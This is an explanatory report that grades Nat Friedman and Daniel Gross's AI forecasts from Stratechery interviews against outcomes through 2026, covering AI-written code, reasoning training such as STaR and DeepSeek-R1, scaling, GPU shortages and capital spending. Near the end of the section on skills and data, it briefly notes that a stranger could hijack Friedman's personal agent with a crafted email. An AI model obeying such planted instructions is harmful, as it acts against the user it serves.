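# Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's AI forecasts on Stratechery, 2022–2024, and how they turned out

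## Who are Friedman and Gross, and which of their statements can be graded?

Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross are technology investors who gave seven interviews about artificial intelligence to the newsletter Stratechery between October 2022 and June 2024. They and Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter, discussed how quickly AI models would improve, whether there would be enough chips, whether AI spending was a bubble, and which companies would do best. ChatGPT was released a month after the first interview. As of December 2026, enough time has passed to check much of what they said.

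Friedman and Gross talked mostly about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and use software. Companies build and run these models mostly on GPUs, a type of chip sold mainly by Nvidia. Training means building a model from data. Inference means running the finished model for users, which costs the company money each time someone asks a question. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (2024), Friedman expected the prices customers pay for models to keep falling by 90% a year, and also talked about companies weighing whether to spend $100 billion on a single cluster of chips. These statements are consistent because training and inference costs can move in opposite directions.

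### Two careers

Friedman started and sold two software companies, Ximian and Xamarin, then ran GitHub from 2018 to 2021, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. GitHub is the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. While Friedman was in charge, it built Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, introduced the pair in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. He called Friedman the architect of Copilot and said Copilot was probably the first AI product to succeed in a mass market.

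Friedman's own account of Copilot is mostly about design. The team began in 2020 and found within a month that demonstrations were easy. Much of the remaining work went into the interface, where the team had to work out how long a programmer would wait for a suggestion and how to make the tool's mistakes bearable. Friedman also tinkered with models directly. One of his projects, natbot, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and take actions there. When he got early access to GPT-4 and plugged it in, natbot improved only a little, and he concluded that a model is good at a task only if its training data holds many good examples of that task. Because he sometimes saw models before the public did, some of what looks like foresight in these interviews may have come from early access.

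In 2010 Gross founded Greplin, which Collison described as a kind of AI search engine, and later worked at Apple. Thompson introduced Gross as Apple's former head of machine learning. Gross described the job more exactly, as "directly responsible individual" for OS Intelligence, a yearly project that combined machine-learning work from across the company. Apple treated it as a "tent pole", one of six or seven priorities for the year. Gross also recalled Apple dropping an early project shortly before its public presentation because the work was not good enough.

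That history gives Gross's remarks on Apple some weight, though perhaps not much, because by June 2024 he had been gone from the company for several years. When asked how Apple had produced Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features it had announced that week, Gross guessed that managers had made the project the top internal priority, and immediately added that this was only a guess.

Friedman and Gross together ran AI Grant, which funded startups building AI products, and NFDG, a venture capital firm. They also put up prize money for anyone who could read a carbonised Roman scroll without opening it.

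### The seven interviews

Stratechery covers the business and strategy of technology companies. John Collison, Stripe's other founder, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison* that Thompson ran the publication alone from Taiwan for many years and was early to the paid-newsletter model. Some articles are free, but the interviews require a subscription, which cost $12 a month or $120 a year according to the public page for the first conversation with Friedman and Gross.

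Thompson usually interviews executives, founders and other analysts, and he told readers in June 2024 that he generally didn't interview investors. He made an exception for Friedman and Gross in October 2022 because they were launching their grant programme and all three men thought that far too little was happening around AI. The series began partly as a way to encourage other people to build AI products. Friedman stated this aim in the first interview, and Thompson reprinted the passage in *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*, a free Stratechery post from March 2023.

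| Date | Subject | Wording available without a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The democratization of AI | Two long paragraphs from Friedman, in Thompson's free post |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT and the near-term future of AI | One exchange, on the blog Marginal Revolution |
| March 2023 | The AI product revolution | Mostly machine-written summaries |
| August 2023 | The AI hype cycle | Mostly machine-written summaries |
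| December 2023 | The human component of AI | Mostly machine-written summaries |
| February 2024 | Reasoning about AI | Mostly machine-written summaries |
| June 13, 2024 | Apple and AI | Full transcript |

Thompson ended the June 2024 conversation by promising listeners another one "sooner than you think", but it does not seem to have come that year. His Stratechery review of 2024 lists the pair only for February and June. A May 2026 copy of *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, Stratechery's index page for the two men, also has June 2024 as its newest entry, though this is weaker evidence because the page lists only three of the seven interviews.

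A statement from one of the four middle interviews counts only where somebody has reproduced the original words. The machine-written summaries cannot support a grade, because a summary might change the forecast by replacing "could" with "will", or merge two speakers so that readers can't tell who made it.

Most of the available record comes from the June 2024 interview, because its full text is public. The October 2022 passages are public because Thompson reprinted them five months later, when ChatGPT had made them look timely. Remarks that led nowhere were less likely to be reprinted, so any score for the early interviews is probably somewhat too high. The only good way to correct for this is to read the paid transcripts.

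Another difficulty is that some statements describe current models rather than predict later ones, as in the surviving piece of the December 2022 interview. In the exchange quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ben Thompson interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Friedman said that models could not yet produce the kind of insight that makes a person rethink the world. He said that ChatGPT, when asked to brainstorm, would offer five obvious ideas, though he admitted that he sometimes hadn't tried two of them. This describes the chatbot well in its first weeks, but Friedman qualified it with "so far" and made no claim about 2023 or 2026. The closest the passage comes to a prediction is the hope that people might stop trusting prose merely because it sounds authoritative.

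### What they stood to gain

Thompson warned readers in the June 2024 introduction that the pair "may be invested in some of the companies we discuss", but he did not list those investments. In the interview, Friedman named Nvidia, the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-labelling company Scale as businesses already making money from AI, and praised the demonstrations of Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition. Readers could not tell from the interview whether the pair had invested in any of these companies. TBPN Digest's *Meta in advanced talks to hire Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* (2025), a machine-written news digest, put the fund at more than $2 billion and named the AI search company Perplexity as one of its investments, but neither detail is reliable. The two men also controlled Andromeda, a cluster of GPUs for startups, which gave them a direct stake in the market for chips.

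Friedman and Gross's financial interests did not all favor promoting AI. Enthusiasm benefits investors who already own shares in AI startups, but those with money still to invest can benefit from gloom. Gross pointed out in June 2024 that a slump would offer careful buyers a much better entry price. He also said the pair ran ten-year funds, for which getting the timing right was "probably everything". That gave them an incentive to form accurate views, though it is less clear that they had an incentive to share all of those views with a newsletter's subscribers.

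Gross had another interest as a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Thompson's warning covered only investments, and nobody mentioned the laboratory in the June 2024 conversation, much of which was about the prospects of OpenAI and its competitors.

Both men then joined Meta, one of the companies they had been assessing. In June 2025, Huang and Weinberg's *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* reported that Meta was close to hiring the pair to help lead its AI work and was discussing a partial buyout of their fund. CTech reported that Gross left Safe Superintelligence and that Sutskever formally took over as its chief executive. After a reorganisation in August 2025, Friedman led the team responsible for putting Meta's AI research into its consumer products, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence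 Labs*.

Gross's job bears more directly on the forecasts. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Gross and the infrastructure head Santosh Janardhan in joint charge of Meta Compute, a new organisation for Meta's data centres and suppliers, according to a Reuters report in DZRH News' *Meta unveils 'Meta Compute' initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg's plan to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity this decade and hundreds over time; one gigawatt could power hundreds of thousands of homes. Friedman and Gross were both still at Meta at the end of April 2026, when Gross told the Stripe audience he was responsible for the company's compute strategy. Checking the pair's forecasts about AI spending against what the big technology companies spent in 2026 therefore means checking them partly against Gross's own work.

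### How the grades work

Each of these forecasts can be given one of five grades: right, partly right, wrong, not yet due, or too vague to grade. One statement from the June 2024 Stratechery transcript can illustrate all five. Friedman said that capital spending for 2025 (the money companies put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips) was "just baked in", and that it would be a real surprise if the big companies cancelled their orders.

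Friedman's forecast was right if those companies went ahead with their 2025 plans, partly right if one or two pulled back sharply while the others carried on, and wrong if companies across the industry cancelled their plans. In January 2025 the only fair grade would have been "not yet due". If Friedman had said only that AI spending was baked in, without giving a year, the statement would have been too vague to grade, because its defenders could have described any fall as a pause.

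Forecasts with no date are hard to grade because there is no point at which they have failed. In October 2022 Friedman proposed a test of whether AI was really learning to reason. If it was, Copilot would start writing "close to 100% of your code in time". The number is bold and quite precise, but "in time" sets no deadline, so in any year when the share fell short, a defender could say the forecast needed longer. If such a forecast comes true, it deserves some credit, though less than one that could also have failed. Forecasts with no number are hard to grade too. Friedman called it "guaranteed" that AI would be "so much smarter" in five years, which sets a deadline of June 2029 but no standard to meet by then.

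Friedman's claim about Copilot is also a conditional forecast, of the form "if A happens, B will follow". Such a forecast can be graded right or wrong only if A happens and the speaker committed to B. Gross made a softer one in June 2024, when he said that if the next generation of leading models turned out to be just okay, it could cause a temporary slowdown in enthusiasm. Impressive models would leave this untested, and even if the models disappointed and enthusiasm held up, he would not be wrong, because he said only that a slowdown "could" follow.

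Some statements can't be graded because they cover most of the possible outcomes. Gross thought that Google might fail to do the bare minimum, that somebody might invent a revolutionary new interface, or that Google might catch up and "bumble their way through it". That was a sensible answer, since Thompson had asked for a view of the company's position, not a bet. Friedman could be more exact when the subject allowed it, and told Patel there was about a 50% chance that somebody would solve the scroll problem within the year. Neither man gave a probability in the June 2024 interview, except perhaps by using the word "guaranteed".

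Each grade applies only to the man who made the statement, because Friedman and Gross did not always agree, and Thompson's own predictions do not count. The transcript has initials before the guests' answers but nothing before Thompson's remarks, so readers can easily attribute a sentence to the wrong person. For example, Thompson said "The most important agent in AI is going to be the local agent" directly after a long answer by Friedman about Apple's software, and the sentence is easy to mistake for a forecast by one of the investors. Friedman replied "Yeah", and then explained why it would make sense for phones to keep using remote models in the short term.

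## Were they right about how fast models would improve?

### The Copilot test

When Friedman proposed his undated Copilot test in October 2022, the tool was far from writing close to 100% of anyone's code. Feldstein (2022), in *AI/ML as Copilot*, quoted Friedman saying in the same interview that the early models alternated "between spooky and kooky", sometimes seeming to read his mind and sometimes producing nonsense. When his team tried a question-and-answer version, most of its answers were wrong and users found it very irritating, so the team built a tool that offered suggestions only when the model's confidence was high.

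The large AI companies now publish figures close to his number. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products in May 2026, according to a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's own institute. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months.

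These are companies reporting on their own products, and the share of code is a fairly poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the answer depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts, for example, and that nobody knows how to convert the share into a speed-up for engineers. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes some Google employees mocking the company's coding AI for making their jobs harder.

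Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) is better evidence because it describes a whole job. Sumner moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Translation suits AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one must do. Anthropic had also bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner had a reason to present Claude favorably. Even so, the rewrite was far beyond what the Copilot of 2022 could have done.

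Friedman's forecast was partly right. Whole companies are at 75% or 80%, and they probably use coding models more than almost anyone else. The forecast may just need more time to prove more accurate.

The kind of product that got there is surprising given the 2022 interview. Friedman contrasted Copilot's small suggestions with an idea he often heard from others, an agent that writes "a huge pull request", meaning a large bundle of changes for a person to review. Pichai described engineers supervising teams of autonomous agents, which is much closer to that idea. This does not count as a failed forecast, because Friedman was explaining why small suggestions suited unreliable models.

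### The steps missing from the text

Gross argued in June 2024 that models reasoned badly because the web text they are largely trained on contains only "the final layer of human cognition". A lawyer's published opinion, for example, leaves out the arguments the lawyer tried and dropped. Gross thought there should be plenty of ways to recover the missing steps. Friedman said Gross had made the point in their first conversation.

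Friedman described two remedies in the Stratechery interview. Laboratories were paying experts, including lawyers, to write out their reasoning. They could also have a model generate the reasoning, as in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* starts with a model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of worked reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the known answer, train the original model on it, and repeat the process with the improved model until it stops improving.

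Here is an invented round with three questions:

| Question | Known answer | The model's attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens come in packs of 12. How many packs for 100 pens? | 9 | 100 ÷ 12 is about 8.3, and shops don't split packs, so 9 | Keep |
| How long is a journey from 9:40 to 11:15? | 1 h 35 min | 11 − 9 is 2 hours and 40 − 15 is 25 minutes, so 2 h 25 min | Discard |
| Is 51 a prime number? | No | No number ending in 1 is prime, so no | Keep |

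The attempt about 51 shows a weakness of the filter, which checks only the answer. The reasoning is false, since 11 and 31 are both prime, but the false rule still goes into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues assumed reasoning that reaches correct answers is better on average, which seems reasonable for questions that are hard to guess.

The model learns nothing from the journey question it failed, and the whole process stalls once the model can no longer solve any new questions. To fix this, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. Given "1 h 35 min", the model might count 20 minutes to 10:00 and another 75 to 11:15. That reasoning is then added to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it alone.

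With the method, GPT-J, a small model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. That was 12.5 percentage points higher than the same model scored when trained to give answers directly, and almost as high as the score of a model 30 times larger.

### How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024, three months after the interview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before it answered.

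OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can say how much the model draws on STaR. *o1 a technical primer* concludes from the announcement and other clues that o1 searches within its written reasoning, without a separate search program.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published far more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with a trial version, R1-Zero, which makes 16 attempts at each question. Simple rules give each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The training method then compares each attempt with the other 15:

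weight = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct reasoning more likely and the wrong reasoning less likely.

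STaR has no equivalent of that negative weight. It discards wrong attempts, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) criticises it for not learning from them. STaR also goes back to the original model in each round, whereas R1-Zero keeps building on its latest version. The two methods share a limit. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score, and R1-Zero learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek gave no hints, but making 16 attempts improves the odds that one of them works.

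R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began going back to check its work, though this stage of training included no human examples of how to do so. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, and afterwards a stage much like STaR, in which the model generated many answers, DeepSeek kept the best, and the model trained on them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the data for that stage at about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning.

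Friedman and Gross were right about this, and it is probably the most impressive technical call in the public record of the interviews. They identified a weakness and a type of remedy, and within eight months two laboratories had shown very large gains from such remedies. They had help, since STaR was already two years old and the press had written about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that Friedman called "something amazing". Friedman also listed several other research paths and said that only one had to work.

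Gross's diagnosis matches the outcome less closely than Friedman's remedy does. DeepSeek's gains with R1-Zero came from problems with answers that a computer could check, not from recovering the steps that people leave out of their writing. DeepSeek skipped human demonstrations because it suspected that human habits of reasoning would hold the model back. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a follow-up that Friedman also named, is closer to what Gross had in mind, since the model learns to fill in unstated reasoning in ordinary web text. Gross had allowed for an approach like DeepSeek's, though, when he said that AI need not learn the way people do, and that people had not achieved flight by copying nature either.

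### Do skills follow data?

Friedman's evidence for his rule that skills follow training data was that GPT-4 had hardly improved natbot, his web-browsing bot. Willison (2022) explained in *nat/natbot* that the bot opened a browser and passed each page's structure to GPT-3 as text. Friedman called it "quite flakey" in the post announcing it.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Friedman gave no success rates, and the bot had other problems that a better model might not fix. For example, even GPT-4 couldn't click a button if the bot dropped it when converting the page to text. Friedman listed ideas for improving the bot on the project's public page, *natbot*, including a better prompt, a better way of turning pages into text, and the ability to use several tabs.

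Later agents support him better. OSWorld, a test introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2024, measures how well models complete tasks in ordinary desktop programs. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 38% for its Computer-Using Agent, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning for operating a screen, mouse and keyboard. So training for computer use made a large difference without a new generation of base model. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human score.

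R1-Zero counts against the strict version of the rule, because DeepSeek gave it checkable problems but no examples of the skill. At Stripe's conference in April 2026, Friedman still said that "the models are what they eat", but he now talked about building tasks and practice environments for reinforcement learning as well as collecting data. His 2024 claim was partly right. The 2026 version is more accurate, and it explains why coding came first, because programs are easy to test and the people who build AI already know how to write them. Gross added that a company can't rerun its budget a million times to see which version of the budget was correct.

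Friedman expected agents to handle more fields well by spring 2027, because people would have done this work by then. That date has not yet arrived. He also acknowledged that better data had not made agents secure. His personal agent could redirect his car to a grocery shop, but he would not let it read his email, because a stranger could take control of it with a well-crafted message.

### Would scaling bend?

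Scaling has a simple picture behind it. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a model's error falls along a roughly straight line as companies add computing power and data, so each further step costs several times as much as the last. Friedman gave three reasons in June 2024 why the line might bend:

- More data might stop producing more intelligence.
- Companies might run out of data that was different enough to teach the models much.
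- The few companies able to train at this scale might each botch a run, through bad design choices or unreliable clusters of chips.

Any of these could produce a GPT-5 that felt like "GPT-4.5", he said, which might in turn reduce spending on data centres.

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. OpenAI reported 94.6% on that year's AIME and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems. Many users were disappointed anyway. They missed GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI restored paying customers' access to it within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a fault in the system for choosing between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on the first day. OpenAI had also already released o1 and its successor o3, so people who had used those had seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

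GPT-5 is a poor test of Friedman's worry because OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4.5, a name Friedman had earlier used as a joke, is the better test. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, charged a great deal for it, and withdrew it from developers that summer. Its gains over GPT-4o were modest on many tests. It looks like pre-training was bringing somewhat smaller improvements than before, but outsiders can't tell whether the first or the second of Friedman's reasons explains this, or whether the model was just too expensive to run. Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, which gives some support to his third reason.

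Progress continued because the laboratories had started to scale reinforcement learning as well. OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that the limits on this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". Friedman had seen part of this by June 2024, when he said that innovation had moved to post-training and that one could do a lot there. Later releases make a general stall unlikely. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, two months after GPT-5 was released. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

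Friedman offered his three reasons as possibilities and gave no odds, so they are too vague to grade, but they were a good list of things to watch.

He was more definite about timing, saying that big new pre-training runs take about three years to produce new models. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is close. But GPT-4.5 was the bigger pre-training run and came 23 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra was out by November 2026, at most 15 months after GPT-5. The forecast was partly right, but it has become less accurate with each release.

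### Video, science and 2029

Friedman had interviewed the creators of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, a day or two before the June 2024 conversation. They saw it as a simulator of the world that happened to make videos. They compared its scale to GPT-1, OpenAI's first small language model, and expected more data and computing power to improve it dramatically. Friedman found this exciting, partly because there is so much more video than text, and asked whether models trained on images and video might be "somehow smarter".

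The Sora team's optimism about video has held up. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes, which is much closer to a simulator than a film clip is. But the credit belongs mainly to the people Friedman was quoting. He himself only asked a question, which is too vague to grade. If he meant to predict that video would be the next source of intelligence, that has not happened so far. DeepSeek got R1-Zero's gains from written reasoning about mathematics, code and logic.

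Gross's larger prediction was about science. He thought people could easily imagine AI doing the work of the current economy but not the new things it might make possible, just as few people foresaw social networking during the telecoms boom of the 1990s. He suggested "a kind of rediscovery of hard science and hard physics", with new drugs on the scale of Ozempic and new kinds of energy. He argued that a lack of intelligence was holding those fields back, so supplying it could create a massive industry.

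He hedged this with "might" and "maybe" and set no date, so it is also too vague to grade. Gross still held this view in April 2026, when he told the Stripe audience that mastery of physics and biology "has to be" a much larger category than anything the industry had produced, if the industry did its job correctly. About miracle drugs, he said people would have to wait and see. His nearest example was cheap diagnosis at home, with a language model interpreting phone pictures or the output of second-hand medical equipment, which would be useful but falls far short of a new Eli Lilly.

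Friedman's guarantee that AI would be "so much smarter" by June 2029 is not yet due. The halfway point is December 2026, and he looks set to be right under any ordinary definition of "smarter". He said at the time that nobody knew the shape of the curve between the two dates. In April 2026 he called the present "the slow part", because people at the laboratories still have to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research. That is a riskier forecast than the guarantee, because steady progress at today's rate would prove it wrong.

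## Were they right about chip scarcity, spending and a bubble?

### The shortage of 2023

Friedman and Gross were already talking about chips in December 2022, when Stratechery listed "the GPU paradox" among the subjects of their interview. Their comments on it are behind the paywall, so they can't be graded, but what the two men did next is a fairly good guide to what they believed.

By mid-2023 companies could hardly get the H100, Nvidia's best chip for AI at the time. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) added up rough guesses at how many each buyer wanted, such as 50,000 for OpenAI, 22,000 for the startup Inflection and 30,000 for each big cloud company. The total was about 432,000 chips, or $15 billion at roughly $35,000 each. Some chips appear twice in that total, once for the cloud company and once for the customer renting from it. Still, $15 billion was a huge amount for Nvidia, whose whole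 data-centre business had brought in $4.28 billion from February to April.

Nvidia couldn't raise output quickly. Only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured the H100, and producing, packaging and testing each chip took about six months. The worst bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Nvidia had to share TSMC's packaging technology with AMD and other chip designers, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*. The memory was also scarce, because it is hard to make.

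Startups also had trouble because cloud companies wanted long commitments and a lot of money up front. *Inside the hunt for AI chips*, an August 2023 report in The Verge, describes the effect on Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski, who had helped run AI Grant. To train a language model, they would have had to pay several million dollars in advance, but their startup had raised less than one million. They instead set up the San Francisco Compute Group to rent out H100s for short periods.

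### Andromeda

Friedman and Gross had a similar idea on a larger scale. Their Andromeda cluster had more than 2,500 H100 GPUs, reserved for startups they had invested in. They advertised it as big enough to train the largest version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, in about ten days. They committed more than $100 million up front, according to a Forbes report cited in Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*, and had over 4,000 GPUs by early 2024.

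A startup training a model needs many chips for a few weeks and then far fewer, so sharing a cluster suits it better than a multi-year contract. Andromeda quickly sold out, and its staff started phoning telecoms companies and crypto miners to find more chips. Clark reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs* that another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was also building a stock of more than 20,000 GPUs to win deals.

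The Andromeda cluster was a bet that chips would stay scarce, and it has been profitable since it started. Andromeda passed $100 million in annualised revenue in 2025 and later raised money as a separate company at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Friedman and Gross no longer have an active role in it. Andromeda's *A view from billions of GPU-Hours* reports that it has grown from one cluster to dozens.

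This deserves some credit as a forecast because the two men put money behind it. But the cluster also helped them attract startups, so it might have been worth the cost even if the shortage had ended within months. They also leased the chips, so it was the owners who had to worry about what the hardware would be worth in five years.

### What happened to rental prices

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told The Verge in August 2023 that supply would probably catch up with demand in the second half of 2024. That was a good forecast. In October 2024, *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reported cuts in H100 rental prices. In 2025 the San Francisco group went on the Latent Space podcast to discuss how to solve "the GPU Bubble" (*SF Compute*, 2025).

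The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Chips for rent without a contract had sold out. Prices seem to have risen further since then, based on two mid-October measures in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

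| Date | Price per H100 per hour | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | About $8 | Amazon's reported cloud price | *Inside the hunt for AI chips* |
| August 2023 | About $2 | San Francisco Compute's target, close to cost | *Inside the hunt for AI chips* |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
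| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual rentals from specialist GPU clouds | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices | EconoTimes |

Only the two SemiAnalysis figures are directly comparable, so the table can't show exactly how far rental prices fell after 2023, but the fall was clearly large enough to matter to the chips' owners. In 2023 a server with eight H100s cost around $370,000, or about $46,000 per chip. At $8 an hour, a chip in constant use would earn that back in eight months. At $1.70 it would take just over three years, not counting electricity or staff.

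### Was 2025 spending "baked in"?

Friedman was right that the big technology companies would not cancel their 2025 orders. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The forecast wasn't especially difficult, since the companies had already placed many of the orders. Thompson said in the same exchange that the money had already reached TSMC, and Friedman agreed.

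Friedman was less sure about 2026, which he called "a question". He thought there could be "little flat spots". In fact, the four companies' plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, using the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026):

- Amazon: about $220 billion
- Alphabet: up to $205 billion
- Microsoft: about $170 billion
- Meta: up to $145 billion

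That is about 80% more than in 2025. Friedman's remark is too vague to grade, because he raised a possibility without saying how likely it was. Still, the June 2024 interview included several reasons why spending might slow down and little to suggest that it could almost double in a year, partly because Gross had asked what could cause a slowdown. Gross also said that AI looked "almost overheated" in some respects and too cheap in others, which fits what followed but would have fitted most other outcomes too.

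### If GPT-5 disappoints

Friedman said investment might fall if GPT-5 felt like GPT-4.5 or if revenue failed to appear. A company whose AI products couldn't bring in five or six billion dollars might ask why it should spend $100 billion on a cluster.

The GPT-5 forecast is a conditional, and it would have been easy to grade if Friedman had said that a disappointing model *would* reduce spending:

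| | Spending falls | Spending keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 disappoints** | Right | Wrong |
| **GPT-5 impresses** | Untested | Untested |

Friedman said that a weak GPT-5 "could" reduce investment. That condition was about half met, since GPT-5 disappointed many users despite its strong test scores. Spending then rose faster than before. The word "could" makes the forecast too vague to grade, but the link he suggested between one model's reception and the whole industry's spending looks weak.

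The companies' earnings calls that autumn help explain why. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* collected their executives' remarks, and all four companies described a shortage of computing capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said, "As fast as we're adding capacity right now, we're monetizing it." Google's finance chief expected supply to stay tight through 2026. Zuckerberg said Meta kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount and then finding uses for more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were selling computing power to thousands of customers, few of whom would have changed their plans because ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o. Meta wanted the capacity for its own products.

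Executives who are spending this much have a reason to say that demand is strong. TSMC's behaviour is better evidence, because it would be stuck with the factories if they were wrong. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about the planned investment, but TSMC went ahead after he had spent three or four months talking to customers, and to their customers, to check that the demand was real.

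### A small winter and idle chips

Friedman also predicted that chips wouldn't sit idle in a "small winter", a temporary fall in AI investment. He said Meta could use spare chips to choose which videos to show on Instagram and to improve its advertising, and AI researchers had far more ideas than they had computing power to test. If the price of an H100 system fell by half and people were saying that language models weren't very good, Gross expected companies with cash or access to debt to "snap those up".

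No small winter has come, so Friedman's forecast has not yet been tested. His reasons were good. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that much of Meta's extra demand for computing came from its core business, as Friedman had described. But a chip that is in constant use doesn't necessarily earn back its cost. Research brings in no revenue at first, and in a real slump the laboratories would have less money to rent chips for it, however many ideas they had.

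Chips can also sit idle during a shortage. Wil Moushey, who runs Andromeda, told Upstarts Media that people were wrong to think there was no spare capacity, and described the company's competition as "unutilized GPUs". A startup may be unable to find 500 chips for a month while a crypto miner has 500 unused, because neither knows about the other or the chips need weeks of testing. Friedman argued about total demand and did not address this mismatch, which was the basis of a business he had helped to start.

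Gross was right about the part of his forecast that can be checked so far. Rental prices fell a long way, and buyers took up the cheaper chips. Andromeda stocked up during dips, such as in January 2025, when DeepSeek's model release unsettled the market. The pessimistic half of Gross's scenario never really happened, because models kept improving, which probably made the chips easier to rent out.

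Thompson also worried in June 2024 that old GPUs might become nearly worthless after a crash, because newer chips do so much more work for the same electricity. The H100, which dates from 2022, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had a year earlier. When every chip is in demand, even an inefficient one is worth running. That could change quickly if supply caught up with demand.

### TSMC and the missing glut

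In June 2024, Thompson told Friedman and Gross that "a massive glut of leading-edge manufacturing" was coming, because Intel was rushing to build factories and TSMC would have to respond. He thought those factories would produce very cheap chips for years after a crash, much as Google bought up unused fibre-optic cable after the dot-com bust. Friedman replied "I'm not worried about that" and said people would find uses for the chips.

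By January 2026 Thompson was arguing almost the opposite. TSMC was cutting back at the time of the interview, and its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. Spending then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and TSMC planned $52–56 billion for 2026. But a new factory takes two or three years to build, so Wei expected the 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. The 2023 shortage had been mainly in packaging, but Wei now said that customers were calling TSMC's silicon itself the bottleneck, and that they had already secured their power supplies.

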